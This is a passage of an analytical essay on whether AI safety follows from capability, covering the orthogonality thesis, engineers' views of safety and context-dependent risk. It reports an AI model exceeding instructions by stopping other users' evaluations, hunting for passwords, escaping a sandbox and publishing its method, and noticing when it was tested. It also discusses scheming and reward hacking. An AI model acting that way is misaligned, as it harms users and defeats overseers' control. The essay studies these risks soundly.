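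The same assumption leads to odd results. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes its "twin sister", which minimizes expected reward and gets the lowest possible score. Scoring that badly is just as hard as scoring that well, because replacing every reward $r$ with $1 - r$ turns one task into the other. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) extends the measure to negative rewards and proves that, on suitably symmetric reference computers, any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, so a highly capable agent that ignored rewards to pursue another goal would score the same as one that repeated a single action forever.

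Legg and Hutter were aware of some of this. They call an agent that acts at random the least intelligent, except for agents that are "actively trying to perform badly". They grant that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) similarly concedes that it is debatable whether intelligence requires goals, then adopts a numerical reward for practicality. Legg and Hutter also say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the world, but they include this system in the environment for convenience. If it were separate, their framework would closely resemble Bostrom's graph, because an engineer could change the goal system and keep the agent.

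So the measure is a less neutral definition of instrumental intelligence than it appears, because it combines capability with a willingness to try for this particular reward. The factory machine's owner can separate the two by changing the machine's goal and running the test again, but this is much harder with a system whose goals nobody can locate. A high score is more informative than a low one, since an agent rarely does well in many environments by accident. But an agent might also work for the reward for reasons of its own, as many people do when they pass exams in subjects that don't interest them.

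### Agents that people could build

Armstrong's argument also uses AIXI, which would pursue any reward signal. So if someone can measure a goal and attach a reward to it, there is an ideally effective agent for that goal, at least on paper. But AIXI is impossible to build, so Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's unlimited resources and some goal $G$, and has it design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue $G$ as well as possible. If the designer would succeed, such a machine is physically possible, even though the designer is not. He then lists what someone who denies this has to believe, for example that a whole society would fail to design a machine with goal $G$ even if it badly wanted one and had a million years and enormous resources.

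These are strong claims, as he says, but the argument has a gap. The imaginary designer would find the best possible machine for goal $G$, but that machine might not be very good. Heylighen could say this about a machine that wanted only paperclips, so the thought experiment makes his position look unlikely but doesn't refute it.

Armstrong points out that humans include saints, serial killers, firefighters and accountants. He thinks that if a human has ever had a certain goal, people who could build a human-level AI could build one with the same goal. To argue for a wider range of goals, he describes a man with a gun to his head, who will put great effort into filing papers, walking dogs or bombing a village. The gun doesn't change how intelligent the man is. Armstrong suggests putting the gunman and his victim into a single program. The gunman's part can be quite stupid, since it only has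 to check whether the task is going well and punish the rest of the program if it isn't.

His best argument about superhuman machines uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing except answer questions accurately. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with goal $G$, which would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served $G$. Together they would be a superintelligent system with goal $G$. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is compatible only with certain goals must therefore think nobody could build an Oracle. This seems to me his hardest argument to resist, because it doesn't depend on how the Oracle works, only on whether it gives its predictions to whoever asks. A critic could reply that an Oracle wise enough to predict everything would refuse to help a murderer, but an Oracle that refuses has goals of its own, and the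 critic must then explain why nobody could build one without them.

Armstrong uses the name "convergence thesis" for the idea that superintelligent machines might start with many different goals but come to share the same few. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Designers who wanted a machine to have goal $G$ would try to prevent such a change, and Bostrom argues that most machines would too. A machine is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change. In some cases an agent would still have a reason to change its goals, for example so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

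Armstrong claims to have made his thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but not to have proved it. In an earlier draft that he posted online for comments, he claimed that if we could construct human-level AIs at all, we could construct them with more or less any final goal. In the published paper, he claimed only that there is "extremely little constraint" on the goals that such AIs could have.

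### Possible agents and likely ones

The claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal. On the strong reading, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the machines people will actually build, so learning how intelligent a machine is should not change our expectations about its goals.

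The three plans, AIXI, the gunman and the Oracle all support the weak reading. They are examples of agents that could exist, but they don't show how common such agents will be. Even if an intelligent agent could have any of several goals, those goals need not be equally likely.

The strong reading has much less support. Armstrong opens his paper with a list of scientists whose characters ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton), including a few who did evil, such as Shirō Ishii. The list suggests that highly intelligent people can have bad characters. But Armstrong picked a handful of famous people to illustrate variety, so nobody could estimate a correlation from the list. Another common argument is that most possible goals leave no place for human beings, so a machine's goal is unlikely to leave one. That would follow if developers picked goals at random, but they don't.

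Bostrom gives reasons to reject the strong reading. He says we may be able to predict a superintelligent machine's goals if we know who will build it and what they want, provided they are competent enough to give it those goals. He also says simple goals are easier to build than human-like ones, which implies that some goals are more likely than others, though the more likely ones are not reassuring.

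In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper accuses people who worry about AI of switching between the readings. When challenged, Cooper says, they defend the easily defended claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible. At other times they write as if they had shown that there is a substantial chance of one, or something stronger. Cooper thinks the wording of Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers encourages this.

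Both papers, however, state their limits. In a section for designers, Armstrong says that real AIs will come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals, and that for those teams the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. In the draft, he describes his target as the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality and everything would be fine. He would count the paper a success if it forced people who believe this to argue for it.

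A defender of the thesis gave a similar answer on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of ideas about AI. He wrote that a claim about every AI has many chances to be wrong, whereas a claim that at least one AI has some property has many chances to be right. He admitted that this "doesn't finish the story", since it would also lead us to expect AIs with circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. But he thought it a much better starting point than guessing what AIs would probably want. Anton Geraschenko, the skeptic in the exchange, agreed that no one should assume all AIs must end up with the same motives, but answered that this is not the only alternative to orthogonality. He was right, because someone can accept that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible and still expect AIs to tend strongly toward certain goals.

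So Cooper's charge is unfair to the main claims of the two papers, but it describes well how people often use them. The thesis removes one reason for confidence, the belief that intelligence alone will make a machine good. But any reason to expect disaster has to come from evidence about how developers train machines and how often they fail to instill the goals they intended.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, illustrates how easily the orthogonality thesis can seem to prove more than it does. He wants developers to add a separate layer to AI systems that checks whether a goal is worth pursuing at all. One objection, which he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would consider distant consequences and other people anyway, because they affect its chances of achieving any goal. Chang replies that the orthogonality thesis is true, and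 that it would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This assumes what the objector denies. His better reply is that a machine with a fixed objective doesn't acquire a reason to question it by pursuing it harder. The paperclip version of the factory machine might think about the townspeople constantly, but only to work out whether they would get in its way. Chang also grants that smarter systems, on average, handle long-term consequences and affected people better. That tendency is compatible with the weak reading of the orthogonality thesis but not with the strong one.

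## The view that safety is part of making AI work

Many engineers find the argument over the word "intelligence" irrelevant, because to them a product that hurts people is a bad product. Stuart Russell, whose example of a climate control system that kills people Mitchell found implausible, often points out that civil engineers have no separate specialty of building bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by building a bridge. By the same reasoning, a company whose machine is brilliant but dangerous hasn't finished building it.

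Russell's point is about who is responsible for safety. Like the definition of a "true bridge", it gives a driver no reason to trust a particular bridge.

### Bridges and jet engines

Russell's comparison is a criticism of his own field. He thinks the big technology companies are like engineers who build bridges without doing the calculations. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview about his research fellowship, he says he aims for general-purpose AI that is "provably safe", so that people can rigorously understand a system's knowledge, goals and future behavior. He hopes to draw effort away from the "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems" that those companies are building, which would be unnecessary if he thought safety came automatically with competence.

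Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, uses a similar comparison to reassure people. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he discusses the fear that a superintelligent machine will escape control as soon as someone switches it on. He compares this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful work that few outsiders could follow. He says anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes expertise. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, nearly two decades before the first jet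 aircraft flew. He expects "iterative refinement", in which mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

LeCun expects safety to come from a machine's design, not from its intelligence. He told TIME that being intelligent is not correlated with wanting to take over, and gave the example of orangutans, which are smart but, he says, have no desire to dominate anybody. This is close to Bostrom's separation of intelligence from goals. LeCun would hard-wire a set of objectives so that the system could not produce an output that broke them, and he thinks writing these guardrails is somewhat like writing laws for people. According to the forum post, he agrees with many people who worry about AI that current language models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat, so his optimism is mainly about a kind of machine that nobody has built yet.

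TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind modern air safety. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and within two years several had broken up in the air. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea off Elba, put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water, and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. Later designers learned from the findings. This worked because, although each crash killed dozens of people, others were still alive to investigate it. LeCun assumes that a failure of superhuman AI would also leave people able to correct it. His opponents deny this, and the history of aviation can't settle the disagreement.

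Even without a final catastrophe, safety may improve too slowly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, accepts the engineers' premise. "Safety and alignment are AI capabilities", he writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), so one might expect them to improve like other capabilities as people use AI for more important jobs. He sees some truth in this but doesn't think that safety will take care of itself. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years for deaths per passenger-kilometer to fall by a factor of roughly 100, halving about every seven and a half years. Barak thinks AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to the equivalent of spaceships in a decade. It is also easier to check whether a plane landed safely than whether a general-purpose AI is safe, because the AI can go wrong in as many ways as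 human intelligence can. An unsafe AI may well be a bad product, but companies could sell it for years before anyone knew how to make a safe one.

### Winning at chess

Much of the engineers' view's appeal comes from the difficulty of separating work on capability from work on alignment. If alignment means doing what the user intends, then a faster processor would make a chess program better aligned, because the people who run it intend it to win and the extra speed would help it win more often.

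Something similar happened with language models. OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-3 only to continue a text, so it might answer a question with a list of further questions. OpenAI then used human ratings to train a version called InstructGPT to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, gives the shift from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of making models more aligned. The change also made them far more useful to customers.

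The oddity in the chess case disappears if alignment concerns what a system aims at, not what it achieves. A weak program that tries to win and loses every game is perfectly aligned with its owner. The faster processor improves its results without changing its aim. The distinction is clear in chess because everyone knows the program's aim. When a language model gives a useless answer, its developers may not know whether it lacked the knowledge, misunderstood the question or was aiming at something else, such as an answer that would please a careless rater. More training might fix the problem in any of these cases. So people who can state the distinction exactly may still be unable to apply it in their work.

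In a 2023 statement, OpenAI calls it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, because they are "correlated in many ways". The company reports that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. But it adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. That ratio could never change if safety and capability were a single property, and calling them correlated also implies that they are two. In the same document, OpenAI warns that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, so it evidently thinks a machine could be capable without being safe.

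The phrase makes better sense as a claim about research. It is plausible that nobody can properly test a method for supervising very capable models without a very capable model to supervise. But it doesn't follow that most work on capability helps with safety. Faster chips, for example, make every model cheaper to train and run, including models with bad aims.

OpenAI sounded less sure in its later *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it admits that it doesn't yet fully understand how capabilities, safety and alignment are related. It calls intelligence "a neutral term" and says that safety is harder to measure, and therefore to optimize, than skills like solving math problems. It still hopes to bring safety and capability together under "a unified objective", and it looks for safety methods that work better as models become more capable. For example, it has used the o1 model's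 reasoning ability to improve that model's alignment. It believes that this approach can extend to superintelligence but says that nobody has proved it.

In the same statement, OpenAI argues that releasing systems step by step helps safety, because developers can apply what they learn from each system to the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a new model can differ from the last in important ways, so that the old precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. The Comet is also an example of this. It flew much higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a greater difference in pressure, and experience with propeller planes had not prepared its designers for the effect on the metal.

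### Following an instruction 99.999% of the time

A commenter on Barak's post objected to his calling alignment a capability. The commenter said that the usual terms separate capability from propensity, and that alignment is about propensity while safety is about both. Barak replied that being able to design a chemical weapon with a probability of at least 50% is a capability, and so is following, with a probability of at least 99.999%, an instruction never to design one.

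The commenter replied that following the instruction requires a propensity as well as a capability. All smart people are capable of avoiding armed robbery, but some commit it even after someone has told them not to. It would be unusual to say that these robbers lacked the capability to follow instructions.

Barak's number does make his point stronger than it first looks. A model that refused 99.999% of the time would still help with about ten out of every million forbidden requests. Some of the people who send such requests will disguise them, perhaps as questions about pesticides or in harmless-looking pieces over several days. The model needs skill to see through this. Let $r$ be the probability that it recognizes a forbidden request, and $w$ the probability that it refuses a request it has recognized. If it helps with everything it fails to recognize, then

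$$P(\text{refuses}) = r \times w$$

The product can reach 99.999% only if both $r$ and $w$ are at least that high. A more intelligent model will probably have a higher $r$. According to another comment in the thread, developers could probably make great progress on refusals, and on resistance to tricks that get around them, just by making models smarter, without affecting the models' goals. But the formula doesn't imply that $w$ rises with intelligence. A pharmacology course would help the nurse who misreads a decimal point, because her problem is with $r$, but it wouldn't help the burglar, whose problem is with $w$.

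Barak expects companies to work on $w$ as well. He thinks alignment will be crucial to making AI useful, so they will have an economic reason to pay for it. One reply was that a scheming AI, which behaves well now to get what it wants later, would also be very useful, or at least appear so until it was too late. This seems the most serious difficulty for the engineers' view, because a schemer would also show the good behavior that customers reward. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on the kind of misalignment. An AI that pursued bad goals immediately would reveal them early, and its developer would lose money.

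Barak prefers to describe the problem as an AI that follows its specification reliably in tests but departs from it when it can tell that nobody is looking, rather than as an AI "pretending" or "faking". He treats this as closely related to robustness. An advantage of his description is that engineers can try to test for it. Still, bridge builders have never had to deal with anything similar, because a bridge's strength doesn't depend on whether inspectors are present.

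### The cost of ruling out harmful plans

A different objection is that safety and performance conflict even when nobody is deceiving anybody. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, a short forum post, argues that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely. The author calls this probably true under fairly weak assumptions but doesn't offer a proof.

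Part of it is easy to prove. Let $A$ be the set of all possible agents, $S$ the safe ones among them, and $X(a)$ the amount of the goal that agent $a$ achieves. The best agent in the whole set can't be worse than the best agent in a part of it, so

$$\max_{a \in A} X(a) \ \geq\ \max_{a \in S} X(a)$$

The wire factory shows what this means in practice. Left to maximize paperclips, the machine picked plan A, which made 10 units and harmed the townspeople. If its owner rules out every plan that harms them, it picks plan B and makes 6. The rule costs her 4 units, a cost that people in the field call an alignment tax. When a faster computer finds plan D, with 30 units and much more harm, the machine that obeys the rule still makes 6 and the tax rises to 24. Her temptation to drop the rule has grown because the search has improved. (The faster computer might have found a harmless plan with 30 units,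 in which case the tax would have vanished.)

However, the formula has "at least as much" where the post has "even more". The difference matters for goals that an agent can achieve completely. For example, a machine that has to add up a column of figures gains nothing by harming anyone once it has the right total.

An engineer could also object that the owner chose the wrong goal. She never wanted to harm the town to make paperclips, and if her goal gives enough weight to the town's welfare, plan A scores worse than plan B. That is correct, and as in the bridge comparison, it makes safety part of the job description. But she has to think of every harm she cares about and give each one enough weight. If she forgets the river, a machine can still make more paperclips by poisoning it.

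The possibility of an unsafe agent also doesn't mean that anyone will build one. The post's author doesn't predict disaster, and recommends researching which AI experiments are unsafe and trying to persuade the main developers while there are still few of them. A commenter suggested that essentially every agent is safe below some threshold of capability, probably not far above an average human, and that more and more agents are unsafe above it. If that is right, people whose experience came from weak systems would have seen little sign of a trade-off and would have had good reason to believe the engineers' view.

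### The average case and the worst case

Some people argue that because being safe is a special case of being capable, work on capability is good for safety. Another forum post, *the special case fallacy*, answers that going to the moon is a special case of getting far from the earth. A ladder also takes people farther from the earth, but nobody should build ladders to reach the moon.

The post's more interesting claim is that the two kinds of work often conflict. A neural network that does well on average may fail badly on inputs chosen to fool it. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. According to the post, making networks more robust against such attacks generally makes them less capable, because good average performance and good worst-case performance compete for the same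 resources. The post suggests that one reason is that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. This makes the network more capable on average, but it also causes interference between concepts, which an attacker can exploit.

The author cites no experiments, but a made-up example shows how the competition could work. Suppose 99% of the requests to a model are ordinary and 1% are tricks. The model at first fails on half of each kind, and each week of training halves its failure rate on whichever kind the developer works on.

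| Weeks on ordinary requests | Weeks on tricks | Ordinary failures | Trick failures | Average failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.8% | 50% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.1% | 6.25% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A developer who has six weeks and wants the best average should ignore the tricks. Splitting the time equally protects far better against an attacker, who sends only tricks, but makes the average almost five times as bad. With twelve weeks, even a developer who cares only about the average should spend three of them on tricks, because there is so little left to gain on ordinary requests. This also cuts trick failures from 50% to 6.25%, which supports the engineers' expectation that safety will improve as developers put more into their products. But an attacker needs only one success, and the same twelve weeks could have cut trick failures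 to 0.8%.

Safety and capability can therefore both improve while competing for resources, though worst-case performance may lag far behind. In *State of AI safety*, Barak (2026) reports that capabilities are improving exponentially while problems with adversarial robustness persist. In his 2025 post, he had asked for AI that would comply with its specifications to any required number of nines of reliability, and said that nobody yet knew how to build it. He also wanted developers to always spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety, which would hardly be necessary if ordinary work on capability produced enough safety by itself.

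### A better van that does more damage

Engineers who hold this view say that a machine has to be safe to do its job well, while their critics say it can become more capable without becoming safer. Both claims can be true of a self-driving delivery van.

Suppose a round counts as a success only if the van delivers every parcel and hits nothing. Out of 1,000 rounds, the van completes 600 and gives up on the other 400 without causing harm. It hits something on 5% of the rounds it completes, so it has 570 successes and 30 collisions. The manufacturer then installs better maps, which let the van complete 900 rounds but don't improve its driving. At the same 5% collision rate, it now has 855 successes and 45 collisions.

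The van causes 50% more collisions, yet it is much better at its job even by a standard that counts every collision as a failure. If the manufacturer had improved the brakes instead and prevented every collision, the van would have had only 600 successes, so an owner who counted successes would choose the better maps.

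## The view that safety depends on how a system is used

Some safety engineers and computer scientists argue that safety and capability can't be the same property, because an AI model has the same capabilities wherever it is used but is safe or unsafe only in a particular use. They see AI models as similar to a delivery van. If the van made its rounds on an empty airfield, its maps, brakes and driving would be the same as before, but there would be nobody to hurt.

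### Reliable parts, lost spacecraft

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson disputes the assumption that accidents won't happen if nothing fails. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

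Her example of reliability without safety is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signals as a sign that the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as intended, but the designers hadn't considered how they would interact.

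Leveson uses human operators as her example of safety without reliability. An operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is unreliable by her definition, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is dangerous in the circumstances. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, contributed to an accident by following their training.

Reliability is close to what many engineers mean when they say a machine works, though it isn't quite the same as capability. These engineers could object that the lander didn't work, since its job was to land. Leveson would agree that the lander's requirements were wrong. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

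Nobody can tell which requirements are safe without knowing the system's surroundings. Leveson says the navigation software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. She also gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but more dangerous to fire in the mall.

### A harmless email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this idea to language models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Suppose a criminal wants an office worker's password. He asks a model for a short email reminding her that a project is due and asking her to click a link. Nothing is wrong with the email itself, because the trap is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write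 emails at all.

Greater intelligence would not help much here. An honest and very experienced secretary would write the same email, because the criminal hasn't told her what the link is for. What the user reveals therefore limits how many more forbidden requests a smarter model can recognize. An AI agent that can open links and read a whole mailbox has more information than a chatbot, but a careful criminal will show it only the harmless part of the job.

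Making a model honest doesn't prevent misuse either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research that found true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarize real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context himself.

They therefore want most defenses outside the model, where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses work against phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past activity, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives because hundreds of requests together may reveal a purpose that no single one does.

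Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim more than the title suggests. They are writing mainly about misuse and say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. They also admit exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make in every context because they are harmful however they are used.

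They originally listed intimate images made without a person's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. Developers can still decide to block all nudes, since this inconveniences users far less than blocking all emails. Even a refusal built into a model can therefore depend on a judgment about how people will use the model.

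### Fewer failures and more harm

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could hardly help anybody design a weapon, because it struggled to stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. GPT-5 knows enough chemistry to be a good tutor, and the same knowledge makes it useful to a poisoner. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything but that people may judge it worse on safety, because it can produce harmful output that GPT-2 can't.

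This comparison concerns the harm a model could do. GPT-5 might still refuse every dangerous request, but a test of refusals alone would miss the difference in what happens when a refusal fails. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of outputs that passed or failed. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm. Safety engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, and Article 3 of the EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as a combination of the two.

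An invented example shows why severity matters. Model A often makes mistakes, but people use it only for small jobs, where a mistake does 1 unit of harm. Model B makes mistakes far less often, so people trust it with large jobs, where a mistake does 1,000 units.

| Model and use | How often it misbehaves | Harm each time | Expected harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on small jobs | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
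| B on large jobs | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| B on small jobs | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| B on large jobs, with a reviewer who stops 95% of the harm | 0.1% | 1,000 before review | 0.05 |

A benchmark that counted failures would make B look a hundred times safer than A. In practice B does ten times as much harm per use, because people give it more important work. If they gave it A's jobs, it would do a hundredth of A's harm. Adding the reviewer also makes B less harmful than A without changing the model itself, so the table shows three different levels of harm for the same model.

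Safety also depends on what users ask for. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their figures, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. It was therefore about seven times as likely to let a sexual request through, and users made sexual requests about 120 times as often. By the formula, the model would let through roughly 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests, a much larger difference than the refusal rates alone show. (The paper prints a smaller number for sexual content than its own formula gives.)

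### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic described a real case much like model B in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers. In the system card, which reports on the model's testing, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned so far, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it can measure, but also believes that it probably carries "the greatest alignment-related risk" of all the models the company had released.

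The company compares this to mountaineering. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote places. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it acts wrongly. It may also use methods that ordinary users find hard to follow, and people have less reason to watch it closely because it works well by itself.

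In one incident, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop a particular evaluation running on a server. It stopped every similar evaluation, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. An equally careless model that couldn't control the server would have done no harm.

Anthropic attributes the higher risk to the model's greater capabilities and the new uses they allow, and says the model's alignment has not become worse. All the severe incidents it reports involved earlier versions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report that excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". So "greatest" here means the largest of several risks that the company considers small.

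These are also a company's judgments of its own product. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that a model this capable could be expected to look aligned whether or not it is. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. If the tests overestimate its alignment, some of the added risk may come from its aims, not just from its skill and the work people give it.

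### Habits that a model takes everywhere

Many people object that some tendencies belong to the model itself. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that developers should sometimes make safety changes to the model and sometimes to the system around it or how people use it. He rejects blanket rules that exclude either approach.

The objection is strongest when nobody is trying to misuse the model. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology urges policymakers to consider what a very capable model will do by itself when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect restrictions. Early versions of Mythos Preview tended to work around obstacles, and sometimes went looking for passwords or permissions they lacked. A developer who trained this tendency out of the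 model would make it safer for a bank, a hospital and a software company, without needing to know which of them would use it.

Defenders of the view can reply that a habit does harm only where it has an opportunity. Anthropic assumes something similar when it assesses risk. For the model to cause harm in one of the ways the company considers, it has to attempt a harmful action and the attempt has to succeed, so

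$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The company estimates the first probability from the model's alignment and the second from its own monitoring and security, but both probabilities depend on the model and its surroundings. Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for a task or when a bug or outage blocked it, so its surroundings affected how often it made an attempt. The model's skill also affects whether an attempt gets past the monitors.

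The importance of skill points to a weakness in Leveson's gun example, because a capable AI system, unlike a gun left in the desert, may be able to change its surroundings. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The computer was supposed to reach only a few approved online services, but the model found a way to get broad internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic notes that the model did not gain access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or to the company's internal systems.

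The claim that safety isn't a property of the model goes too far, and it becomes less true as systems get better at changing the situation they are in. The danger of gasoline, similarly, depends on both how people store it and what it is. A sealed tank makes a great difference, but so would replacing the gasoline with water. The weaker claim, that nobody can work out how safe a system is from its capabilities alone, still holds.

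### Capability as a warning sign in European law

The EU's AI Act uses capability as a sign of danger in its rule for general-purpose models, which can end up in almost any product. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 111*, says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models.

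Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact ones if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips that each did $10^{15}$ operations a second would reach that threshold in less than 12 days.

According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a company can contest the classification by using the model's capabilities to show that the model doesn't present a systemic risk. In effect, the company would argue that its model is less capable than the amount of training suggests, which would make little sense as a defense if more capable models were safer.

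The lawmakers could be wrong, and their rule is not evidence about how models behave. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers have no meaningful basis for choosing any particular amount of computation as a threshold for safety risks. A computation threshold is practical because a company can calculate the amount before anyone uses the model, but it will become a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Under the Act, the Commission can change the threshold for that reason.

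The EU's AI Act also takes use into account. According to *Recital 110*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also depends on misuse and on the model's autonomy and access to tools. A study for the EU's Joint Research Centre gives bias as an example of a risk that comes from reach. A biased model can become a problem for a whole society if enough people use it, even when it is far from the most capable model available.

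### What "AI safety" should cover

If harm depends on more than the model, people who study only models may be defining AI safety too narrowly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, AI safety includes designing filters for phishing emails written by AI, studying bias in hiring software, and studying deception by future machines. Making a model more capable does not count unless the aim is to reduce harm.

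They reject two narrower uses of the term "AI safety". The first restricts it to catastrophes that future systems might cause. They reply that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that it learned from text containing them, so it is arbitrary to study one and leave out the other. The second treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work like Bostrom's on what goals an intelligent machine could have. They want researchers on all these harms to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

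Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that their definition would lead to less harm. A research community that chose projects only for how much harm they would prevent should do better than one that first excluded research on present-day harms, or research that wasn't engineering. The reasoning is the same as in the proof about the alignment tax, but it depends on the community being able to recognize the best projects. Funders have to guess which those are, and a small group focused on one danger may achieve more than a large group working on many.

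They consider the worry that work on preventing catastrophes would lose priority, and answer that it would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't prevent the most. Someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of killing everybody will suspect that it would, and could accept their definition without changing any priorities.

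## Does the argument for catastrophic risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

People who think AI could wipe out humanity usually give an argument about intelligence, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon suspect that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. A simpler argument has the fault they suspect: doctors can prescribe morphine, and somebody can be a doctor and know no medicine, so somebody who knows no medicine can prescribe morphine. Both premises are true, but "doctor" means a physician in the first and anyone with a doctorate in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

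Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument for catastrophic risk from two premises:

- **Singularity claim:** superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- **Conclusion:** superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

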